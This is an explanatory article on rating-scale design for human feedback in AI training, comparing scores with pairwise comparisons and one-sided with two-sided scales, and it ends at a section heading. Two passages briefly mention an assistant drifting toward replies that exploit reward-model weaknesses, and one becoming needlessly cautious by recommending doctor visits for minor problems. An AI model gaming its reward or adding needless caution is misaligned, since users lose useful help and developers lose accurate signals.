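# Designing rating scales for human feedback on AI responses, and the measurement errors they produce

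## How a judgement of an AI response becomes a training signal

In the development of AI assistants, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's responses. Developers use these judgements to train a model towards responses that people judge good, and to evaluate the finished model. The people who give them are called raters, annotators or labellers. Most work from a screen that shows a user's question, one or more responses, and a form. The form usually asks for a rating or a comparison. A rating is a score for one response on a stated scale, such as 1 to 7. A comparison is a judgement of which of two responses is better, or has more of some quality.

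Training can use only what the rating form records. If a rater finds a response accurate but condescending, a single quality score, a choice between that response and another, and separate scores for accuracy and tone would each record something different about that opinion. Rating scale design, long studied in psychology and survey research, deals with these choices and the errors they introduce into the data.

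### From the rater's screen to the trained assistant

A team might want to measure how cautious and how direct its assistant's replies to medical questions are, and use the ratings in training. Suppose a user says they take tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. One reply says that only a doctor can judge and recommends an appointment. Another advises against ibuprofen because it can raise blood pressure, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol.

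Developers usually use judgements of those replies to train the assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still treats it as the standard framework. RLHF has four steps.

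1. A language model that has already trained on human-written example answers produces two or more replies to the same question.
2. A rater reads the replies and fills in the form. For a comparison, the stored record consists of the question, the preferred reply and the other reply.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of such records. It takes a question and a reply and outputs a number that predicts how good people would find the reply. Where the records are comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model links the numbers to the choices: it turns the difference between two replies' hidden scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them.
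4. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the assistant towards replies with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model it started from, since it could otherwise drift towards replies that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

In the last step, the reward model scores replies that no rater has read. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the final stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. So the raters' habits can affect replies well beyond the cases they saw. If they favoured the reply that recommended a doctor's appointment because it sounded responsible, the assistant may end up recommending appointments for problems as minor as a splinter.

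Liu and colleagues give a real example of how little a preference record contains. Someone asked who the South African president was. An older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is worth checking recent sources. GPT-4's answer was preferred. It was more up to date, but it was also longer and more careful, and the record does not show which of these differences led to the preference.

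### The questions that developers have put to raters

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games before anyone applied the method to chat. They showed contractors two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The contractor picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they couldn't be compared, and took three to five seconds on average. The team recorded a tie as an even split between the two clips and left out the incomparable pairs. They asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. That observation comes from working experience with very short clips, and a medical reply takes much longer to judge.

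Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine replies to each prompt, because one ranking yields many comparisons (6 pairs from four replies, 36 from nine). These rankings trained the reward model. The contractors also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply gave harmful advice, and the researchers used these ratings for evaluation. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose the better of two replies, and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected over 1.4 million such comparisons and preferred the two-way choice mainly because it allowed the greatest variety of prompts. Its raters judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, since a reply can be both helpful and unsafe, as with instructions for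 making a bomb.

Other teams went back to scores to record more than which reply won. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, had raters score each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They argue that scoring verbosity separately lets a reward model distinguish length from quality, which a model trained only on choices between replies may confuse. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that raters would not anchor on it. Kirk and colleagues wanted a format that encourages subjective judgement and captures strength of preference, and they point out that scores can be converted into rankings but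 not the reverse. They also acknowledge that the slider takes more thought, which makes a person's own scores noisier, and that one person's 70 may not equal another's. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) keeps the hidden-number slider for written and spoken replies and adds a two-way choice that allows ties.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in consumer chat products are the crudest scale. They offer two options and no guidelines, and they collect ratings only from users who choose to press them.

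It is hard to tell how closely any of these formats matches what large developers collect today. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that most leading models came with little detail about their preference data. Published research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, are playing a growing role. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might include "mentions the effect on blood pressure" and "names an alternative". *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight and combines the criteria to produce the reward, so checking a reply against one known correct answer is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) relies less on human raters. Several frontier models propose criteria, another stage merges them into a checklist, and either a fixed rule or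 a model judge checks each item. Both are research proposals, so they are weak evidence about commercial practice.

Model judges may not rate responses as people would. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people from the online panel Prolific independently rated the same models on five traits, two of which, guardedness and boldness, resemble caution and directness. The two sets of ratings, averaged for each model, correlated at .51 across the traits and at .63 for guardedness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges that score student essays, warns against relying on such correlations alone. A judge can rank essays as people do and still score them too severely, and its standards can change when its developer releases a new version. If the new version is more lenient, its higher scores would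 look like pupils' progress in a school, and could look like an improved assistant in a training run.

### Labelling as a kind of survey

Social scientists have studied for decades how people fill in forms, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that AI developers should use this research. Survey respondents and labellers both read a question on a screen and choose from a fixed set of answers, and surveys and labelling projects both need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. However, a survey estimates something about a population, while labels are used to predict judgements on new cases, and a labeller may answer one question hundreds of times in a row. The mental work is still similar, and Eckman and colleagues divide it into comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. A rater of the ibuprofen reply has to decide what "cautious" means, recall what they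 know about the drug, form a view of the reply, and choose the option that fits that view.

Errors can occur at each point. Respondents who want to save effort take the first acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. Some show acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or give high ratings whatever the question. Context affects answers to opinion questions most, because people often form an opinion only when asked for it. Much human feedback consists of opinions.

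The most direct evidence that screen design affects labels comes from an experiment by Kern and colleagues (2023), in which labellers marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Labellers who saw the two questions on separate screens applied both labels more often than those who saw them on one screen, and models trained on their labels performed better. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) reports that, across five designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 52 to 59 per cent, the share labelled hate speech ranged from 27 to 34 per cent, and the accuracy of the resulting models varied by two to three percentage points.

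That result is solid for yes-or-no labels on tweets. Much of the rest of the 2024 paper consists of explicit hypotheses drawn from survey research. They seem plausible for ratings of chat replies, which resemble answers to opinion questions more than tweet labels do, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Construct, reliability, validity and artefact

The construct is the quality that the designer wants a rating to measure, and it can be hard to define. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply denigrates a protected group. Their construct also changed between stages. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first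 in the final evaluation, so "Which reply is better?" meant different things in the two datasets.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same response gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose raters score two replies for accuracy from 1 to 5, and every rater gives a correct but curt reply a 2 and an incorrect but polite reply a 5. They all give the same scores a month later. These ratings are reliable but not valid, because they measure politeness instead of accuracy.

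Evidence of validity therefore has to come from outside the ratings. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual kinds, which for a caution scale would amount to the following:

- the question covers all of what the team means by caution, such as warnings and referrals, and not only the part that is easy to count;
- the ratings track an external standard, perhaps a pharmacist's assessment;
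- they correlate with other measures of caution and do not correlate with unrelated qualities such as spelling.

Reliability is easier to compute, so it is tempting to rely on it alone. Wang and colleagues raised agreement between annotators on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Part of the gain came from clearer guidelines, and part from keeping the three annotators who agreed most and discarding replies on which opinions remained far apart. About half of all annotations were dropped in the process. Removing disagreement in this way necessarily raises the measured agreement. It may remove careless work, but it may just as easily remove accurate ratings from someone who noticed that an appealing reply was wrong.

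Low reliability in human ratings limits how strongly a model judge can be expected to correlate with them. In the study with Prolific raters, the human averages had reliabilities between .31 and .62. Even for an error-free judge of the same traits, the highest expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, which is about .79 for guardedness, the most reliable trait, and .56 for the least reliable ones. The observed correlation of .63 for guardedness is therefore closer to the expected maximum than it would be if that maximum were 1.

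An artefact is a pattern in the data caused by the scale or the rater rather than the responses. The seven-point spread in Kern and colleagues' experiment is an artefact because raters judged the same tweets using different screens.

### The parts of a rating

A simple equation keeps these errors apart:

rating = true quality + rater's leniency + shared bias + random error

or, for rater *i* and response *j*,

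$$R_{ij} = Q_j + L_i + B_j + E_{ij}$$

Leniency is a rater's tendency to score higher than other raters across all responses, and its value is negative for a severe rater. Shared bias is an error that raters have in common about a particular response. Random error covers slips, fatigue and distraction. Christiano and colleagues accounted for random error in their reward model by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time.

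Suppose the reply with the doctor's appointment deserves a 2 on a five-point caution scale. A lenient rater adds one point, another because formal medical vocabulary leads every rater to score higher, and a third through a moment's inattention, so the recorded score is 5. If the team averages scores from many raters, leniency and random error largely cancel, and the average settles near 3. Adding more raters won't bring it down to 2, because they all add the same point for the vocabulary.

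Agreement between raters cannot reveal that point either. Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so a statistic based on their agreement counts $B_j$ along with $Q_j$ as signal, and a stronger shared bias can raise the measured reliability. Tests of the reward model have the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on whether raters' working conditions and emotional state affect their preferences, notes that developers usually test a reward model on judgements held out from the same pool of raters. Such a test cannot detect a bias common to the pool. Nobody has yet measured how much bias raters' working conditions and emotional state introduce.

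*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) develops a closely related equation, with an item-level error, a stable annotator tendency and situational noise. The item-level error comes from ambiguous or difficult items, on which annotators may all make the same mistake, so it overlaps with shared bias but is not identical to it. The paper applies the model to 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and then judged the pooled answers again two months later. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). When an error meant an answer that the annotator later rejected, they varied more between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Four annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but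 the reversal shows that the results depend heavily on what counts as the correct answer.

The equation's weak spot is its assumption that each response has one true quality. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI replies about mental health, and their intraclass correlation on one factor, boundaries, was 0.087. This means that roughly nine per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes it to the experts' differing professional frameworks and argues that an average of their scores would represent no expert's actual view. Chew and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each annotator a personal truth, made up of a common part and a stable deviation. The medical team may need both the single-truth and the personal-truth versions. Raters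 can probably agree on how many warnings a reply contains and how plainly it answers, but whether it is *too* cautious depends on how each of them weighs a needless appointment against a missed danger.

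## Choosing between scores and comparisons

The medical team has to decide whether raters will score one reply at a time or choose between two. On a caution scale from 1 to 7, a rater might give a 6 to the reply that recommends a doctor's appointment and a 5 to the one that advises against ibuprofen. In a comparison, the same rater would pick the first reply as the more cautious.

The scores place both replies near the cautious end, one point apart, while the comparison records only which reply ranked higher. But some of the extra information in the scores is about the rater. A stricter rater with the same opinion of the replies might have given them a 4 and a 3. The choice of format therefore depends on how much of the extra information is signal rather than noise.

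### Turning choices into hidden scores

Comparisons record only winners, so developers need a model to turn them into numbers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one in 1927. It gives every item a hidden score and assumes that people perceive the difference between two scores with some random error. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) analyse a simple version in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, in which the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

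$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the hidden scores, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A's hidden score is 0.5 higher than B's, the probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. If the gap is 1.5, the probability is about 0.82, and with no gap it is 0.5. The two models hardly differ in practice. With σ at 1.7, Thurstone's model gives 0.62 and 0.81 for the same gaps of 0.5 and 1.5.

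The formula also works in reverse. If a share $p$ of raters pick A over B, the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 82 votes out of 100 imply a gap of about 1.5. Gaps also add, so if A is 0.5 above B and B is 1.0 above a third reply C, then A is 1.5 above C. The model therefore predicts that 82 per cent of raters would pick A over C, even if nobody has compared them. This prediction assumes that a single hidden score explains every choice.

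The method measures large gaps poorly. If all ten raters pick A, the formula gives an infinite gap, and ten votes are too few to tell whether the true probability is 0.95 or 0.999. When pairs are close, people often change their choices if asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat comparisons of AI replies after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

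Those rates are similar to what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, though they look low. A rater who picks A with probability 0.82 on each occasion will make the same choice twice with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or 0.70. For a rater who picks A with probability 0.62, the figure is 0.53. So we should expect this kind of inconsistency from careful raters comparing moderately similar replies.

### What a comparison cancels and what it loses

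The equation for a rating, with its terms for true quality, leniency, shared bias and random error, shows the main advantage of comparisons. Suppose rater *i* forms an impression of each reply and picks the one with the higher value. The choice then depends on the difference:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{iA} - R_{iB} &= (Q_A + L_i + B_A + E_{iA}) - (Q_B + L_i + B_B + E_{iB}) \\
&= (Q_A - Q_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (E_{iA} - E_{iB})
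\end{aligned}
$$

When one rater compares two replies, the rater's leniency, $L_i$, affects both impressions equally and cancels out. Suppose reply A deserves a 6 and reply B a 5. If a severe rater scores A one point too low and a lenient rater scores B one point too high, A gets a 5 and B gets a 6, which is the wrong order. Either rater would have picked A if they had compared the two replies. A comparison also removes differences in range, since a rater who only uses scores from 3 to 5 still puts the replies in the same order as one who uses the full scale.

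When one person scores both replies, subtracting one score from the other can remove that person's leniency, as a comparison does. Comparisons therefore help most when different people would score different replies, or when each person scores too few replies for the team to estimate their leniency.

Comparing two replies removes a bias shared by all raters only if it affects both replies equally. If formal medical vocabulary makes every rater see more caution, and only reply A uses it, A keeps that advantage. Personal taste can also affect the comparison. A rater who dislikes all referrals to doctors is harsher only on replies that contain one, such as A, so the effect doesn't cancel when A is compared with a reply that has no referral.

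The first thing a comparison loses is the absolute level. Add any constant $c$ to both hidden scores and the gap is unchanged:

$$(s_A + c) - (s_B + c) = s_A - s_B$$

Comparison data cannot reveal $c$, so Shah and colleagues fix the hidden scores to sum to zero. This matters to the medical team because if both replies omit a dangerous interaction, one of them still wins, and the record looks the same as one from a pair of excellent replies.

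If the team records only the winner, it also loses the size of the gap. A vote for A is the same whether A is 0.5 or 1.5 points ahead. The team can recover the gap by collecting repeated votes on the same pair or by asking raters how much better the winner is.

Comparisons also place replies on a common scale only if some chain of comparisons connects them. In RLHF, both replies in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so no human choice directly links a reply about ibuprofen to a reply about a rash. The reward model has to infer how they compare by generalising from the text. Even when all the items are connected, the error depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues consider two groups of items with thorough comparisons inside each group and a single pair joining them. For a fixed number of judgements, their bound on the total error grows with the cube of the number of items,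 but only with the square when the links are well spread. Spreading the links well doesn't require comparing every pair. Of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 replies, a few hundred well-chosen ones can link the whole set.

### When comparisons are more accurate

Kirk and colleagues point out that scores can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up to the work by Shah and colleagues, explains that this doesn't make scores always at least as good as comparisons, because people may make different kinds of errors in the two formats.

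Shah and colleagues tested that assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each task's 100 workers to give either scores or comparisons. Workers giving scores typed a number, such as the distance between two cities. Workers making comparisons saw two questions and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons and measured how often each format gave the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error.

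| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
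| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparisons had less error and took less time in all seven tasks. The advantage varied greatly and was smallest for taglines, which workers judged on originality, clarity and relevance. Judging taglines is probably the closest of the seven tasks to judging a chat reply.

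A lower error rate doesn't settle the matter, because one comparison also carries less information than one score. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out the smallest error that any method of estimation can guarantee in the worst case. For $d$ items and $n$ judgements, spread evenly, the average squared error per item is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } k\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

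where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a score, $\sigma_o$ the noise in a comparison, and $k$ a multiplier that depends on how large the quality gaps are relative to the noise. Both errors grow with $d$ and shrink with $n$ in the same way. Comparisons therefore win if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, and once there are enough judgements for the result to hold, the threshold doesn't depend on how many there are.

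The theorem is too imprecise to locate that threshold for a real project, because it only gives limits for $k$, and the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one. Its practical value is in the condition itself and the resulting advice to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the actual quantities from five workers at a time, for the three tasks that allowed it. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three. They also gave much more accurate values for distances (squared error of 0.168, against 0.330 for scores) and somewhat more accurate values for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar noise, the errors were effectively tied (0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons).

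### Agreement on translations and paintings

A study of machine translation is closer to AI feedback. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students score 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compare the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers repeated some items to check each student's consistency, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

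Raters agreed with each other only slightly more when comparing responses than when scoring them (alpha was 0.239 against 0.231), although comparing is supposed to be easier. They were also more consistent with their own earlier answers when comparing (0.509 against 0.401), but with so few participants this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

The researchers then standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's spread. Agreement between raters rose to 0.282, higher than for comparisons. Standardising cancels out differences in leniency, as comparisons do, but after the data has been collected. It works when raters judge similar sets of replies. If one person scores all the bad ones, subtracting their average removes real differences in quality.

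Kreutzer and colleagues also trained one reward model on standardised scores and another, a Bradley–Terry model, on comparisons. The model trained on scores ranked translations more accurately, as judged by the edits needed to match a human translation. Their raters said that scoring forced them to weigh different types of error against each other, and that comparing was hard when two translations were similarly bad. A tie in a comparison also did not show whether both translations were good or both were poor.

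The strongest recent evidence for comparisons comes from a study of Chinese paintings, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Five experts in each of three categories scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then compared the same paintings in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

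Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to differences in how experts use the scale. An expert who adds a point to every painting still ranks them in the same order, so leniency alone can't explain it. The coarseness of the scale may matter more, since 50 paintings have to share five scores. The comparisons also took far more work, as each expert gave 250 scores but made 3,060 comparisons. However, the advantage persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

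The researchers still needed the scores, because comparisons alone gave each category its own arbitrary units. To anchor the rankings to the 1-to-5 scale, they used paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on. The results from two ways of fitting the comparisons then differed by an average of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without the anchors.

### When scores and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people prefer the same AI replies when they score them as when they compare them. Thirteen crowdworkers scored 1,000 replies from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same replies in 500 pairs and chose the better reply or "equal". Both groups had the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined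 the answers of three. It treated the higher-scored reply in each pair as the chosen one, and equal scores as a tie.

The formats gave different answers for 59.4 per cent of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58 per cent for people, but its results show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged a larger set in the same two formats.) The full results for human raters were:

| | Comparison favours first reply | Comparison favours second reply | Comparison is a tie |
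|---|---|---|---|
| First reply scores higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Second reply scores higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Scores are equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent of all pairs. In another 45.0 per cent, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so three quarters of the disagreement comes from counting "equal" as a third answer. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

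It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the format, because different people gave the scores and the choices, and people disagree even when they use the same form. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by checking a fourth worker against the other three, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent between scores and choices in the table under the same half-credit rule. These figures aren't fully comparable, because three people's combined answers should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have an effect. But the headline figure can't be read as the share of judgements that would change if the team switched forms.

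The second finding concerns evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human raters then judged the selected replies against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

The score-trained and comparison-trained models each looked better when people judged replies in the format that model was trained on. When people made comparisons, replies selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1 per cent of the time, those selected by the score-trained model 39.2 per cent, and unselected Alpaca replies 33.9 per cent. When people gave scores, the score-trained model improved on unselected Alpaca replies by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3.

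With human judges, only half of this pattern is convincing, because the other half is a difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions, which could easily be chance. The reversal was clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different type of reward model. The score-trained model led by 47.7 to 42.0 per cent when the judge gave scores, and trailed by 43.9 to 47.3 per cent when it made comparisons. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the scores to choices before training, so the training formula doesn't explain it. A team that trains on comparisons and evaluates only with comparisons may therefore overestimate its progress.

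### Why seeing two replies changes the judgement

People can prefer one option when they choose between two and the other when they judge each alone. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later name a price for each. One bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. The explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the prize and adjust downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point.

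In that experiment, the type of answer changed along with the number of options shown. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews a different kind of reversal, which depends on whether people see options side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes a well-known example with two dictionaries, one that has 20,000 entries and a torn cover and another that has 10,000 entries and looks new. People value the intact dictionary more when they see only one of the two, but prefer the one with more entries when they see both.

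*The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) attributes this to how easy each feature is to judge alone. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. In the medical example, a brusque tone is easy to judge alone, like the torn cover, while the completeness of the safety advice is hard to judge, like the number of entries. A rater who sees only one reply may not notice that it doesn't mention blood pressure, but the omission is obvious next to a reply that does.

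Joint evaluation can mislead as well. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found in four studies that people average the information about an option they see alone but add it up when they see two options together. A mediocre job on a strong CV lowers the evaluation when the CV is seen alone. By analogy, adding a bland tip about drinking water to a good medical reply might lower its score but help it win a comparison, so comparisons could encourage padding.

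One result from Bansal and colleagues separates the two kinds of reversal. They compared scores from 1 to 7 for replies shown in pairs with scores on the same scale for the same replies shown alone. The implied winner or tie differed in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. That suggests the presence of a second reply on the screen matters more than the type of answer raters give, although ordinary disagreement again accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

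In one of the paper's examples, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules. Raters who scored the replies separately listed broken rules and gave the first reply 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three raters who compared the replies preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". This example shows that raters' criteria can shift, but it doesn't establish a general direction, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with accuracy counting for more in comparisons.

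### Style and the case against comparisons

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons make judges vulnerable to being swayed by style. They used four open-weight language models as judges and ran each comparison in both orders to offset any preference for a position. They first recorded which reply each judge preferred in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. They then had the losing reply rewritten to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts unchanged, including any errors.

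The rewrite changed the winner in about 35 per cent of comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the judges scored each reply from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the result held for large and small judges.

A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also resist distraction, so the low flip rate could mean that scores are insensitive. Two further experiments address this. In the first, both replies followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. Scores were tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, while comparisons gave a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, even though the judges could declare one. In the second, one reply broke some of the instructions. Judges reliably identified the worse reply in both formats until the researchers made it more assertive. Accuracy in comparisons then fell sharply, particularly when the reply broke only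 one or two of the three instructions. Accuracy in scores stayed stable, so the scores could evidently detect real faults.

Tripathi and colleagues also found that low-ranked models moved up a leaderboard built from comparisons when their replies were made more assertive. The shifts were smaller on a leaderboard built from scores. They also found cycles, in which A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, in 7.6 per cent of samples with one judge and 10.8 per cent with another. If a judge's comparisons reflected a single hidden score for each reply, cycles could arise only through noise.

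This is good evidence about those model judges, whose task in the formatting experiments was to check compliance with explicit rules, but much weaker evidence about people. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the replies that human raters preferred and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, although all the replies were short. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises research showing that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are and favour replies that agree with them. Both tendencies are shared biases in the rating equation, and neither scores nor comparisons remove them.

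### Which format to use

Comparisons work well when a team needs to rank replies to the same question, for example to train a reward model or choose between two versions of an assistant. They are particularly useful when each rater judges too few replies for the team to estimate that rater's leniency. Scores work well when the team needs an absolute measure, for example to decide whether replies are cautious enough for release, whether caution has changed over time, or whether both replies in a pair are unsafe. They are also better for criteria that a rater can check in one reply, if style might distract the rater from them. Raters should score some of the same replies so that the team can separate their leniency from real differences in quality.

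How people will see the replies also matters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general, and that the right one depends on the goal. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* gives the example of voters, who compare candidates before an election but judge the president alone afterwards. Most users of an assistant see a single reply, so a difference that raters notice only side by side may not affect users' satisfaction, though it may still affect their health if the difference is a missing warning.

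A project that needs to know both which replies are better and how good they are can collect many comparisons and a smaller set of scores to anchor them, as Zhao and colleagues did. HelpSteer2-Preference also combines the two, adding comparisons to existing scores. A short pilot of both formats, with the same raters and replies, will show which is less noisy for the quality being rated. For training, the medical team could ask raters which of two replies to the same question is more cautious. Before release, it should have raters score replies one at a time, including a few that a pharmacist has already judged dangerous.

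## Choosing a one-sided or a two-sided scale

A one-sided (unipolar) scale runs from none of a quality to a great deal of it, for example from "not at all cautious" to "extremely cautious". A two-sided (bipolar) scale runs from one quality through a midpoint to its opposite, for example from "too cautious" to "too direct". With five options each, the two look nearly the same on a rater's screen, but the third option means "moderately cautious" on the first and "about right" on the second. A reply can easily fit one of these descriptions and not the other.

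### One question in three forms

The medical team could put its question to raters in any of these forms:

| Question | Options | Meaning of the first option | Meaning of the middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bipolar item: "What do you think of the balance between caution and directness?" | much too cautious, a little too cautious, about right, a little too direct, much too direct | far more caution than the rater wants | the balance the rater wants |
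| Two unipolar items: "How cautious is this reply?" and "How direct is this reply?" | not at all, slightly, moderately, very, extremely | none of the quality | a medium amount |
| One statement: "This reply is cautious." | strongly disagree, disagree, neither agree nor disagree, agree, strongly agree | firm rejection of the statement | no clear view, or a medium amount of caution |

Menold (2014), in *Effects of Rating Scale Polarity on Attitude Measurements with Latent Variables*, describes the midpoint of a bipolar scale as a conceptual zero and the midpoint of a unipolar scale as the middle of a single dimension. Höhne, Krebs and Kühnel (2020), in *Measuring Income (In)equality*, point out that a bipolar midpoint labeled "neither/nor" suggests indifference, while one labeled "partly/partly" suggests mixed feelings. On a scale from cautious to direct, "neither cautious nor direct" would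 suit a vague reply, and "partly cautious, partly direct" would suit a reply with some of each. "About right" records only that the rater wouldn't change the balance between the two.

The agree–disagree form measures how strongly a rater agrees with a sentence, which is only loosely related to how cautious the reply is. A rater who finds the reply moderately cautious may strongly agree that it is cautious because they are sure of it. A rater who strongly disagrees may mean that the reply contains no warnings, or that it is reckless. Raters also tend to agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence), which would raise the caution score of every reply.

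### Why "not cautious" does not mean "direct"

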